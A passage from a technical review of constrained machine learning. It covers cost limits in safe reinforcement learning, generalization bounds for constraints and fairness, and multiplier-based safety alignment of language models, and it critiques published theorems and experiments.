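Averaging over seeds hides further violations. In the Hopper task above, the ordinary update had an average cost of 24.5 with a standard deviation of 6.2. If the runs are spread evenly around that average, nearly half of them break the limit of 25. Spoor and colleagues ask whether developers should train with a stricter limit than they need. This seems sensible for anyone who will deploy the policy from a single run.

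The limit applies to the average over episodes, so a robot with no unsafe steps in nine episodes and 250 in the tenth meets a limit of 25.

### Which error causes the violations?

The clearest evidence points to optimization error. In Safety Gym, CPO and the multiplier methods used the same networks, and the multiplier methods nearly complied, so compliant networks existed and CPO failed to find them. A robot that barely moves will usually keep these limits, and even a tiny network can represent that policy. A network that is too small could still contribute to violations if it can't represent policies that balance safety and productivity, but it can't make the limits impossible to meet.

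Implementations of the same algorithm can differ in whether they keep a cost limit. On the humanoid speed task, Ji and colleagues compared their implementation of TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier against two other implementations. Theirs earned 72% of the unconstrained reward at 2.38 times the cost limit, while one of the others earned 71% and stayed within the limit, at 0.79 times. Step sizes and starting values can cause such differences. OmniSafe's documentation page *Lagrangian Methods* warns that a large initial multiplier or learning rate can lead to low reward, and a small one to violations.

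Lost reward often has the same cause. Tomilin and colleagues lowered one PPO setting, which restricts how far a single update can move the policy, from 0.3 to 0.1. On a box-pushing task, this change alone raised the reward of three constrained methods from 25–34 to about 81. The starting point also matters. On the hardest robot-arm task, nearly all the methods broke the limit when they started from a policy trained without constraints, although PPO with a multiplier met it when trained from scratch.

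Estimation error is harder to isolate because each simulated step supplies new data and allows more training, so a longer run reduces both errors. One can still estimate the noise in the average cost used to update the multiplier. Safety Gym used 30 episodes per update for the point robot and the car. If the cost of an episode has a standard deviation of 50, the measured average is typically off by about 9, more than a third of the limit. An experimenter could separate the two errors by collecting more episodes per update while keeping the number of updates fixed.

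Results also vary between tasks and seeds. In tests by Tomilin and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval extended about 40% either side of the mean with three seeds, the number used in Safety Gym, compared with 22% with five. On two tasks, the three-seed interval was misleadingly narrow because the first three runs happened to agree. A violation in a single task with three seeds is therefore weak evidence, although averages over 18 environments are more reliable.

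None of these four studies isolates the effect of approximation error. Achiam and colleagues, Ray and colleagues, and Spoor and colleagues each used one network size for all their runs. Their sizes differ, but so do their tasks and algorithms. Tomilin and colleagues replaced the robots' sensor readings with camera images, after which rewards fell and the limits became harder to keep. That changed what the robot could observe as well as what the network had to compute, so the result can't be attributed to the network alone.

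In one test, the trained networks may have departed from the ideal class. Spoor and colleagues plotted reward against the robot's cost in the Hopper task. The curve was steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again. The best trade-off over all policies is concave, so it can't get steeper as cost rises. The networks must therefore have fallen short of it somewhere, unless noise or the smoothing of the curve created the bend. Training networks of several widths on that task, each with the same data and enough updates to stop improving, would show whether the bend disappears as the networks grow.

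## Do constraints met on training data hold on new data?

Most supervised models learn from a fixed set of examples, whereas a simulator gives a reinforcement-learning agent fresh data at every update. A network that meets its constraints on a fixed training set can violate them on new data, because training fits its weights to those examples. Classical theory can rule this out for small models with plenty of data, but its bounds are usually too loose to be informative for large networks. In several experiments, large networks met fairness constraints on training data but violated them on test data.

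### Uniform convergence

For a model chosen in advance, the average loss on a large sample is close to the true average. Training, however, searches through many models and may settle on one whose losses happen to be low on this particular sample. The theory therefore requires the sample averages of all models in the class to be accurate at once. This property, uniform convergence, means that with probability at least 1 − δ,

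$$\Big|\mathbb E_{\mathcal D_i}[\ell_i(f(x),y)]-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N\ell_i(f(x_n),y_n)\Big|\le\zeta_i(N,\delta)\quad\text{for every } f\in\mathcal F,$$

where $\zeta_i$ shrinks as the number of examples N grows. A model that meets a limit on the sample then exceeds it by at most $\zeta_i$ on new data. This is the estimation error ζ in the bounds of Chamon and colleagues. For losses between 0 and B, they give two formulas for it:

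$$\zeta_i=B\sqrt{\frac1N\Big[1+\log\frac{4(2N)^{d}}{\delta}\Big]}\qquad\text{or}\qquad \zeta_i=2BR_N+B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

In the first, d is the VC dimension defined earlier. In the second, $R_N$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely the best-matching model's losses follow random signs assigned to the examples, averaged over many draws of the signs.

The VC dimension d of a ReLU network is at least roughly its number of weights. For a small network with d = 1 million, trained on 100,000 examples with B = 1 and δ = 0.05, the first formula gives ζ = 11. This bound is uninformative because no loss can exceed 1. Getting ζ below 1 takes 17 million examples. Getting it down to 0.01 takes about 270 billion, and even that would let the chatbot in the earlier example do twice the permitted harm.

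The second formula is no better if the network can fit noise. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed in 2017 that standard image networks can fit completely random labels. If a network can get a loss of 1 on every example with a positive sign and 0 on the rest, $R_N$ is ½, so the first term alone is 1.

### Counting information instead of weights

Newer bounds depend on how much information a trained network contains, which can be much less than its number of weights suggests. The simplest is the Occam bound, a version of which appears in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026). Suppose a code chosen before seeing the data describes a model in k bits. There are at most $2^k$ such models, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the true loss of every one of them exceeds its sample loss by at most

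$$B\sqrt{\frac{k\ln2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

PAC-Bayes bounds generalize this. They start from a prior, a probability distribution over models that doesn't depend on the data, and the bound gets looser the further training moves from it. As *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) explains, these bounds hold however the learner selects the model. A developer could therefore train with multipliers and then apply a PAC-Bayes bound to each constraint separately.

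VC, Rademacher and many PAC-Bayes bounds are still vacuous when applied to the weights of language models, meaning they exceed the worst possible loss, according to *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025). Better compression has produced informative bounds in some cases. Earlier work got them by storing each weight in 4 bits. *Requential Coding* (2026) compresses models further, and for models trained on 2 billion tokens, its bounds and the true test loss improve together as the models grow. The work on verifiable rewards compresses only the change that fine-tuning makes to an existing model. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) gives bounds for language models that grade outputs, and such a judge could supply the harm score.

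An informative bound can still be too loose for a strict limit. Suppose one kilobyte (8,000 bits) is enough to describe a fine-tuned chatbot, given the original model. If the chatbot's harm on the sample is 0.005, the Occam bound requires 111 million examples to guarantee that its true harm is below 0.01. A sharper version for models with zero harm on the sample requires about 555,000. Both guarantees cover the model reconstructed from the description, so a developer who compresses a network to obtain one has to deploy the compressed version.

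### When the sample excludes the best model

Even if ζ is tiny, enforcing the limits on a sample can pick the wrong model. In the two-model example of Chamon and colleagues, mentioned at the start, a model is a pair of weights $(\theta_1,\theta_2)$, either (1, 1) or (1, 0). Their expected losses are 1/16 and 1/8. The true constraints are $\theta_1\ge1$ and $\theta_2\le1$, and both models meet them. On a sample, the constraints become

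$$\theta_1\ge1+\bar\tau\,\theta_2\qquad\text{and}\qquad\theta_2\le1+\bar\tau\,\theta_1,$$

where $\bar\tau$ is the average of N random numbers between −½ and ½. If $\bar\tau$ is positive, the better model (1, 1) fails the first constraint. If $\bar\tau$ is negative, it fails the second. The average is exactly zero with probability zero, so the learner always returns (1, 0), even though a class of two models is as easy to learn as a class can be.

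Solving the dual problem on the sample fixes only half of the cases. When $\bar\tau$ is negative, the dual value is close to the correct 1/16. When $\bar\tau$ is positive, the dual value is close to 1/8, and reaching it takes a multiplier of about $1/(16\bar\tau)$. This multiplier is about 22 for a typical sample of 10,000 and grows with more data. Chamon and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this example because neither model is strictly feasible.

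Loosening both sample constraints by 0.01 would readmit the better model in more than 99.9% of samples of 10,000. But Chamon and colleagues point out that looser limits may also admit models that violate the true constraints and look better than any admissible model, and that good estimates of how much to loosen are rarely available. For a safety limit, a developer who wants the true limit to hold would tighten the sample limit by ζ rather than loosen it, which uses up some of the margin and so raises the multipliers.

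### Larger networks, scarce data and tight limits

The earlier bound on lost performance is (1 + Δ)(Mν + ζ), where Δ measures the size of the multipliers. A richer network lowers ν but raises ζ, and tight constraints magnify both by increasing Δ. Suppose, for illustration, that a network with n units trained on N = 100 million examples has Mν = $1/\sqrt n$ and ζ = $\sqrt{n/N}$. These rates have the typical form.

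| Units | Mν | ζ | Bound on lost performance, Δ = 5 | Same, Δ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.61 | 5.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 1.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.61 | 5.2 |

The middle size is best, but with Δ = 50 even its bound is uninformative for losses between 0 and 1. Bringing the bound back down to 0.12 would take about 5,200 times as much data.

The theorem bounds the constraint violation by ζ alone, and ζ is lowest for the smallest network, at 0.001. But the theorem also assumes that some network satisfies each limit by more than Mν. Harm can't be negative, so no model can satisfy a harm limit of 0.01 by more than 0.01. Only the largest of the three networks has an Mν below 0.01, and its ζ allows harm to exceed the limit by up to 0.1, ten times the limit itself.

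Real networks don't always follow the classical tradeoff. Their test error often keeps falling as they grow well past the size needed to fit the training data perfectly. *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime* (2022) found that fairness constraints can reverse this. It studied MinDiff, which penalizes differences between groups and is part of a Google software toolkit. Larger networks had lower error without MinDiff, but among networks trained with MinDiff to meet a given fairness limit, smaller ones could have lower error. The classical tradeoff may therefore be a better guide to constrained training than to ordinary training.

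### Small groups

Each constraint has its own ζ, which depends on the number of examples from its own distribution. Fairness constraints often protect small minorities. If a constraint applies to a group that makes up 1% of the data, its ζ is about ten times what the full data set would give, because ζ shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt N$ in both formulas.

The number of groups matters less because it enters the bounds only through a logarithm, but it still has a noticeable effect. Suppose a model fixed in advance gives positive decisions to half of each of 100 groups, and a developer measures each group's rate on 1,000 of its members. A measurement is typically off by 1.6 percentage points, and the worst of the 100 is typically off by about 4.

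Chamon and colleagues tested a fairness constraint on COMPAS, a data set of criminal defendants. The constraint required the classifier to predict reoffending in each racial group at a rate no more than 1 percentage point above the overall rate. Without it, a simple logistic classifier predicted reoffending for 52.2% of African-American defendants in the test data, compared with 38.4% of all defendants. The constraint cut this difference from 13.8 points to 1.5, with almost no change in accuracy. African-American defendants make up more than half of the data, and their rate was still half a point over the limit. A rate measured on 600 people, for example, has a standard error of about 2 points, so the excess could easily be chance, and a test set of this size can't confirm compliance with a 1-point limit.

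### Fairness in training and on test data

Larger networks have violated fairness constraints by larger margins. Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, trained a standard image network to detect five conditions in chest X-rays. They wanted it to work equally well for men and women, and measured performance by AUC, the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than one without it. Three of their methods added a penalty to the training loss, each based on a different definition of fairness. The table gives the difference in AUC between men and women, averaged over the five conditions.

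| Penalty in training | Training images | Validation images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.047 |
| Equal loss | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.028 |
| Equalized odds | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.087 |
| Disparate impact | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.076 |

All four networks appeared fair on the training images, but two of the penalties nearly doubled the gap on the test images. The equal-loss penalty reduced the gap, but performance became less equal across age groups for the condition where it helped most.

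The X-ray results are weaker evidence than they appear, because the test set had only 234 images, about 105 of them of women. If 15 of those women have a condition, an AUC of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.07, as large as most of the gaps in the last column. The validation set had nearly 45,000 images, and its gaps are much smaller. Most are larger than the training gaps, which fits the overfitting explanation, but only by about a percentage point or less.

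Their face-recognition experiment is more convincing. Cherepanova and colleagues trained the network to separate women's faces more widely than men's, to help it tell women apart. On new photos of people from the training set, this cut the accuracy gap between men and women from 6.3 to 1.4 points. On 9,177 photos of 1,000 people the network had never seen, it widened the gap from 4.2 to 8.1 points. Because the improvement didn't extend to new people, an estimate of ζ should count people rather than photos, which leaves a much smaller sample. The method changed the training objective without adjusting any multiplier, so the result concerns fairness interventions in general more than dual methods.

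A large network can make a constraint on error rates ineffective by classifying every training example correctly. It then has no errors in any group, so it satisfies any limit on differences in error rates. The fairness penalty has no effect, and training continues as if there were no constraint. *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime* calls this an "illusion of fairness". A learned multiplier would have the same problem, since it rises only when the constraint fails on the training data. Limits on how often each group gets a positive decision are less vulnerable, because perfect predictions still violate them when the groups have different rates of positive labels.

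The remedies so far mostly keep the network from fitting the training data so closely. The MinDiff study added early stopping, penalties on large weights, and flooding, which keeps the training loss above a chosen level. *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks* (2023) describes the same overfitting and proposes training the whole network normally, then applying the fairness constraint to the last layer only. With the other layers fixed, the constrained step searches a much smaller class of functions, which should lower its ζ.

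### Separate data for the multipliers

Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, proposed fitting the weights to training data but adjusting the multipliers according to constraint violations on separate validation data. There is only one multiplier per constraint, whereas a network may have millions of weights, so there is much less room to overfit the validation data.

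Their first algorithm makes this precise by rounding the multipliers to a finite grid. For each point on the grid, the training data alone determine a model, so the list of possible models is complete before the validation data play any part. With m constraints whose losses have a range of 1, the validation violations of every model on the list are, with probability at least 1 − δ, within

$$\sqrt{\frac{m\ln(10/\varepsilon)+\ln(2m/\delta)}{2N_{\text{val}}}}$$

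of the true ones, where $N_{\text{val}}$ is the number of validation examples and ε is a tolerance for the optimization. The size of the network does not appear. With one constraint, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.023 for 10,000 validation examples and 0.0023 for a million. The VC formula gave 11 for a network with a million weights.

This bound compares validation data with new data, but it doesn't show that the model satisfies the constraints on the validation data. To show that, the theorem requires the training data's ζ to be small compared with the margin of strict feasibility, so the size of the network still matters. It also assumes an oracle that solves each training problem, and its guarantee applies to a random mixture of models. A second algorithm doesn't need the oracle but requires losses that are strongly convex in the weights, which excludes ordinary neural networks.

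Cotter and colleagues therefore tested simplified versions with no guarantee. In one simulation, designed to encourage overfitting, a classifier had to detect at least 97% of positive cases. Using two data sets consistently brought it closer to that target on test data than using all the data for both purposes, but slightly reduced its accuracy. The benefit was greatest for the largest network, which had 100 hidden units, and smallest for a linear model.

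Cherepanova and colleagues also applied the penalties to held-out validation X-rays, but this did not help. The average test gaps were between 0.054 and 0.091, compared with 0.047 for the network with no penalty. However, they applied the penalties directly to the network, so training could fit millions of weights to those images. In Cotter and colleagues' method, by contrast, the validation data influence the weights only through the multipliers.

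*Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees* (2023) later found a smaller benefit when it compared the methods on Adult, a census data set, with a limit on the difference in positive decisions between groups. Models trained with two data sets met the limit on new data only slightly more often than models trained with one. Their error rates also varied more from run to run because fewer examples were left for fitting the weights.

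A constraint that only just holds on a sample will fail on new data about half the time, even without overfitting, so using separate data solves only part of the problem. The 2023 method adjusts the sample constraints so that the true constraints hold with a probability the user chooses. In the Adult tests, it achieved the chosen probabilities, which ranged from 60% to 95%.

### Limits that apply to almost every input

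All the limits so far apply to averages. Boero and colleagues study the stricter requirement that a loss stay below its limit for almost every input (that is, with probability one). A learner can enforce this only at the points in its sample. A model that meets the limit almost everywhere also meets it on the sample, so, unlike in the two-model example, the sample never excludes an admissible model, but it may admit many inadmissible ones. If one prompt in a million is of some dangerous type, a sample of 100,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none, in which case training provides no information about how the model handles such prompts.

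Each input z now has its own multiplier λ(z), and the Lagrangian, with the limit set to zero, is

$$L(f,\lambda)=\mathbb E_{\mathcal D_0}[\ell_0(f,z)]+\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}[\lambda(z)\,\ell(f,z)].$$

As usual, multipliers measure how much the optimum would improve if the constraint were looser. Here the expectation already weights each input by its probability, so the best multiplier is

$$\lambda^\star(z)=\frac{\text{sensitivity of the optimum to the limit at }z}{\text{probability of }z}.$$

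An input with a large multiplier strongly affects the solution but rarely appears in the data. Boero and colleagues prove that if no multiplier exceeds γ, the dual values for the sample and the true distribution differ by at most $2\zeta_0+\gamma\zeta$, where $\zeta_0$ is the error for the main loss and ζ is the error for the constraint.

Their one-dimensional example shows what can happen without such a cap. The learner chooses a number θ to minimize (θ − 1)², subject to θ ≤ x for almost every x, where x is random and can be arbitrarily close to 0. The solution is θ = 0, with a loss of 1. On a sample, the learner sets θ to $x_1$, the smallest x it has seen, for a loss of (1 − $x_1$)². The optimal loss is sensitive only to the constraint at x = 0, which has probability zero, so the multiplier there is infinite.

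How quickly the error shrinks depends on how often x is close to 0. If x is uniform between 0 and 1, the error is of order 1/N. If the probability of a value below x is about $e^{-1/x}$, the error is of order 1/log N. For each case, the table gives a limit that the learner's error in the loss stays within 95% of the time. The second case uses $e^{1-1/x}$ so that the probabilities reach 1 at x = 1.

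| Examples | Uniform x | Small x extremely rare |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 0.27 |
| 1 million | 0.000006 | 0.14 |
| 1 billion | 0.000000006 | 0.09 |

The uniform case also has an infinite multiplier, yet learning is fast there, so a cap on the multipliers is sufficient for fast learning but not necessary. In both cases, the learner's choice breaks the constraint only when x is below $x_1$. With 1,000 examples, that happens for at most 0.3% of inputs, with 95% confidence. The large error is in the estimate of how much the constraint reduces performance, so a learner can satisfy the constraint on nearly every input and still be far from the true solution.

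Boero and colleagues propose clipping the multipliers at a chosen γ when they are too large. They prove that this is equivalent to letting the model exceed the limit at some inputs, with a penalty of γ per unit of average excess. Such a penalty tends to concentrate the violations on the few inputs where meeting the limit would worsen the objective most. In the example with uniform x, the clipped solution is θ = 2/(2 + γ), which breaks the constraint for 17% of inputs at γ = 10 and for 2% at γ = 100. A smaller γ makes the problem easier to learn but permits more violations. This is a serious drawback for a safety limit, because the inputs that clipping exempts may be the rare, difficult cases that the limit was meant to cover.

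The guarantee is even weaker for neural networks. The solution of the sample problem satisfies the limit on new inputs with probability at least 1 − $\zeta_I$, where $\zeta_I$ is the uniform-convergence error for the yes-or-no question of whether the limit holds. For large networks, the classical formulas for $\zeta_I$ are as loose as those for any other loss. The guarantee also doesn't limit how severe the remaining violations can be.

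Boero and colleagues tested the approach on a network that predicts whether a team of language-model agents, described by their prompts and the links between them, will solve a coding problem. The problems came from two standard collections, MBPP and the less common HumanEval. They first trained the network normally, then set the limit at the third quartile of its training losses, so the normally trained network exceeded it on a quarter of the training examples. They repeated the experiment with 10 random seeds.

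The constrained network had fewer very high and very low losses. On HumanEval, the paper's results chart shows 11.2% lower loss and 10.0% higher accuracy than with ordinary training, although the paper's text gives 8% and 7.5%. On MBPP, the loss was 41.1% higher, but accuracy fell by only 0.7%. The network may mostly have become less confident on those problems, which raises the loss even when predictions are still correct. Clipping the multipliers at 5 made the results more consistent across seeds.

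## Do the guarantees carry over to language models?

The guarantees carry over only in part. The ideal problem is easier for language models than in the earlier settings, because the best policy has an explicit formula and strong duality follows from ordinary convexity. But the published bound for networks assumes that a network can imitate every policy on every prompt, which no language model can do. Much of the theory needs only a network that imitates one particular policy, and experiments with 7-billion-parameter models are consistent with that weaker assumption. Even if that assumption holds, the limit applies to a learned score, which may be wrong.

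### A limit on a learned harm score

Developers commonly align language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and further training steers the language model toward responses that the reward model scores highly. A penalty keeps the trained model close to a reference model, usually the same model before this training. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues published in 2024, adds a second learned score for harm and limits its average.

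Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, state the limit as a required improvement over the reference model. If π(y | x) is the probability of response y to prompt x, the problem is

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E_\pi[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathbb E_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E_\pi[g(x,y)]-\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g(x,y)]\ge b.$$

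Here r is the learned reward, g is a learned safety score (a harm score with its sign reversed), b is the required margin and β is the penalty weight. With $h=g-\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g]-b$, the constraint is $\mathbb E_\pi[h]\ge0$.

This setup treats a whole response as one action, so the factor 1/(1 − γ)² from the reinforcement-learning bound disappears. Response length still matters because small differences between two models add up over the tokens. If their next-token distributions are 0.001 apart at every token, their distributions over 500-token responses can be up to 0.5 apart.

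### The ideal optimum

When all policies are allowed, average scores are linear in the response probabilities and the KL penalty is convex, so the problem is convex. Strict feasibility then gives strong duality without the need to patch functions or average occupancy measures.

The best response also has a formula. For a multiplier μ, let

$$\pi_\mu(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z_\mu(x)}\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)+\mu h(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

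where $Z_\mu(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the reference model with good responses made more likely and bad ones less likely. Solving the formula for r + μh and substituting the result into the Lagrangian gives, for every policy π,

$$L(\pi,\mu)=\beta\,\mathbb E_x[\log Z_\mu(x)]-\beta\,\mathbb E_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\mu)\big].$$

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. So $\pi_\mu$ is the only best response, and the dual function is

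$$d(\mu)=\beta\,\mathbb E_x\Big[\log\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)+\mu h(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)\Big].$$

Suppose a chatbot has one prompt and two possible responses, a harmful one with a reward of 1 and a refusal with a reward of 0. The reference model gives each half the time, β is 0.1, and average harm may not exceed 0.1. With multiplier μ, the optimal policy gives the harmful response with probability $1/(1+e^{(\mu-1)/0.1})$, which equals the limit at μ = 1.22. As with the entropy bonus in reinforcement learning, the right multiplier determines a single policy, and that policy meets the limit, so primal recovery is automatic over the ideal class.

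### Three ways to set the multiplier

The formula for d involves only the reference model's responses, so a developer can find the ideal multiplier before training. Huang and colleagues sampled 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, scored them, and minimized the resulting estimate of d. They then trained the language model once with direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits a model to pairs of better and worse responses, using preferences generated from the combined score r + μh. One run took about 15 hours on a single GPU, at least 25% less time than they estimate for methods that keep changing the multiplier.

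Estimating the multiplier requires many responses per prompt. In the paper's tests, the estimate stabilized with about 600 prompts, but it was too high with fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, especially for strict margins. One reason is that reweighting n sampled responses can produce a KL divergence of at most log n from the sample, which is 4.9 for n = 128, so the sample can't represent an ideal policy that is further than that from the reference model.

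*Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) repeatedly trains the model on the combined score, measures how safe its own responses are, and adjusts the multiplier. Safe RLHF instead updates the model and the multiplier together in small steps. This avoids fully training the model for each multiplier but can oscillate, as in the earlier examples. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) describes all three approaches as versions of one algorithm and adds an optimistic version of the joint updates.

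| Approach | Source of the multiplier | Role of the ideal class |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot | Formula for d, estimated from the reference model's responses | Sets the multiplier used in training |
| Repeated | Safety of the trained network after each round | Appears only in the analysis |
| Joint updates | Safety of the current network after each small step | Appears only in the convergence proof |

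Other methods don't adjust a multiplier. Li and colleagues describe one from 2024 that trains with several fixed multipliers, and one from 2025 that relabels the preference data so that a response that violates the safety guidelines always counts as the worse one in its pair.

A developer can also approximate the ideal policy without training a network. For each prompt, the system draws many responses from the reference model and returns one of them with probability proportional to exp((r + μh)/β). The number of draws needed grows roughly exponentially with the KL divergence between the ideal policy and the reference model, so a divergence of 10 requires on the order of 20,000 draws per prompt.

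### The published bound for networks

Zhang and colleagues bound what is lost when a network replaces the ideal policy. They assume that for every policy π there is a network $\pi_\theta$ such that, on every prompt, the response probabilities of the two differ by at most ν in total, and their KL divergences from the reference model also differ by at most ν. If no value of r or h is larger than M in size, then

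$$0\le D_\theta^\star-P_\theta^\star\le(M+\beta+M\|\mu_\nu\|_1)\,\nu,$$

where $P_\theta^\star$ is the constrained optimum over networks and $D_\theta^\star$ is their dual value. The proof is the one for supervised learning, with an extra βν for the change in the KL penalty. The multipliers $\mu_\nu$ again belong to the ideal problem with every constraint tightened by Mν.

If scores go up to 50 points (roughly the range in the paper's plots), β is 0.1 and the multiplier is 1, the bound on the loss is about 100ν, so a gap of ν = 0.01 would allow a loss of about 1 point.

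The multiplier itself can be further off. Zhang and colleagues show that the networks' best multipliers $\mu_\theta^\star$ differ from the ideal ones by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\alpha}\big(M+\beta+M\|\mu_\theta^\star\|_1\big)\nu},$$

where α is the curvature of the dual function at its minimum. The results of Huang and colleagues give an idea of its size. The slope of d is the average of h, so its curvature is the rate at which the predicted safety margin rises with the multiplier. Between multipliers of 0.90 and 1.13 the predicted margin rose from 3.47 to 4.24, a rate of about 3.3. With that curvature and the numbers above, a gap of 0.01 allows an error of almost 0.8 in a multiplier of 1. The result also assumes that the networks' multipliers already lie in a region around the ideal ones where the dual function is strongly curved, so it partly presupposes what it proves.

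### Counting policies

No language model comes close to satisfying the assumption about ν. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are $50{,}000^{50}$ possible 50-token prompts, or about $10^{235}$. Even if the only possible answers are "yes" and "no", there are about $2^{10^{235}}$ policies that give each prompt one fixed answer.

If a network is at a distance below 1 from one of these policies on some prompt, it gives that policy's answer with probability above ½. The same network therefore can't be this close to two different policies on every prompt. A network with a trillion 16-bit parameters has $1.6\times10^{13}$ bits, so its weights have at most $2^{1.6\times10^{13}}$ settings. There are $1.25\times10^{14}$ prompts of three tokens, more than the number of bits in the network, so even on these prompts alone there are far more policies than settings. For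 almost all the policies, no setting is within a distance of 1 on every prompt, so ν is at least 1.

The problem gets worse when more answers are allowed. If a policy can answer a 50-token prompt with any of the 50,000 tokens, similar counting shows that ν is at least 1.99996, close to the maximum possible distance of 2.

The theorem doesn't apply when ν is 1 or more. It requires strict feasibility, meaning that some network has an average h greater than Mν, but h never exceeds M, so no such network exists. For a language model of any realistic size, the theorem's two main assumptions can't both hold.

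Zhang and colleagues give two reasons to expect a small ν. The first is that large language models are universal approximators, but this argument fails here because the network would have to be astronomically large. The second is that developers keep aligned models close to the reference model. This reason is better, but it supports a different assumption, that the network has to imitate only certain policies near the reference model.

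### Imitating one policy

The formula for the Lagrangian shows how much a network needs to imitate. Let $d_\theta(\mu)$ be the highest Lagrangian value that any network reaches at μ, and let κ be the smallest average KL divergence $\mathbb E_x[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_\mu)]$ that any network achieves. Then

$$d(\mu)-d_\theta(\mu)=\beta\kappa.$$

This equation is exact and doesn't involve ν. It implies that, at the networks' own best multiplier, their dual value is within βκ of the ideal one. For this gap to be small, a network only needs to be able to imitate the single policy $\pi_\mu$ well, on average over prompts.

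A small κ also keeps safety close to the ideal. For a fixed network, the Lagrangian is a straight line in μ that never rises above the curve d, and its slope is the network's average h. The slope of d is the ideal policy's average h. If the line comes within βκ of the curve at μ, and the curvature of d near there is at most C, then the slopes differ by at most

$$\sqrt{2C\beta\kappa}.$$

In Huang and colleagues' experiment, β was 0.1 and the curvature near μ = 1 appears to have been below 5, so the bound is roughly √κ. A network with κ = 0.01 would be within 0.1 points of the ideal policy's safety score. This guarantee is useful, and a developer could estimate κ from sampled responses, but the estimate of $Z_\mu$ tends to be too low, which leads to an underestimate of κ.

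We have good reason to expect κ to be fairly small when β is large, because the reference model is itself a network and other networks compute the scores. But the ideal policy can be much harder to compute than the reference model or the scores. A language model writes one token at a time, so to imitate $\pi_\mu$ it has to predict at each token how well the possible continuations will score.

As an extreme case, suppose the prompt contains the product of two 512-bit primes, and a response earns 50 points for giving either prime. A reference model that guesses at random succeeds with probability about $10^{-154}$. With β = 0.1, the reward multiplies the odds of a correct response by $e^{500}$, or about $10^{217}$, so the ideal policy almost always factors the number. Checking the answer takes one division, but no known network could produce it token by token. A strong reference model and an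 easily computed score therefore don't guarantee a small κ.

### What the optimistic method assumes

The optimistic method of Li and colleagues predicts the next policy and multiplier, then uses these predictions to correct the actual updates. For the ideal class, they state that the last policy and multiplier approach the solution, with an error bound that shrinks by a fixed factor every round.

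That rate can't be right in general. If harm in the earlier chatbot example is recorded in units 100 times as large, the harmful response scores 0.01 and the limit is 0.001. The same policy solves the problem, but the multiplier has to be 122 instead of 1.22. With the recommended step size, the multiplier rises by at most 0.0015 per round, so if it starts at zero, it is at most 1.5 after 1,000 rounds. According to the theorem, its squared error should be below $10^{-9}$ by then. The mistake is in the proof, which multiplies an inequality by a negative number without reversing it. The steps before that error still show that the policies converge to the solution, but they don't give a rate.

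Li and colleagues assume that some network is strictly feasible and conclude that strong duality holds for networks. But strict feasibility doesn't guarantee strong duality when the set of policies is nonconvex. They assume that the set of weights is convex, and one of their lemmas treats the set of policies as convex too, but a convex set of weights can produce a nonconvex set of policies.

The trigonometric example from the start shows what can go wrong. Suppose a model has one weight t, between 0 and π/2, and gives three responses with probabilities

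$$p_1=0.1+0.3\cos t,\qquad p_2=0.1+0.3\sin t,\qquad p_3=1-p_1-p_2.$$

The first response has a reward of −1 and the others have 0, and the second response's probability must be at most 0.28. The set of weights is convex, every response always has a probability of at least 0.1, and t = 0 is strictly feasible. Without a KL penalty, the highest expected reward that satisfies the constraint is −0.34 and the dual value is −0.22, so the duality gap is 0.12. With a uniform reference model and β = 0.01, the gap is still above 0.1.

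Their error bound for networks also has a problem with long responses. One of its terms is the training error divided by the square of $p_{\min}$, the smallest probability that the model gives to any complete response. With 100-token responses from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about $10^{470}$ possible responses, so $p_{\min}$ is at most $10^{-470}$. The training error would have to be below roughly $10^{-940}$ for the term to be small.

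The method may still work in practice. In a test with two responses, ordinary joint updates kept oscillating while the optimistic version converged to the solution. Li and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model using PPO with an optimistic update for the multiplier, and it reached higher reward and safety scores than a model trained with ordinary joint updates. But they deliberately chose step sizes large enough to make ordinary updates unstable, so the comparison shows only that the optimistic update helps at those step sizes. It might not beat a well-tuned standard method.

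### Requested and achieved safety margins

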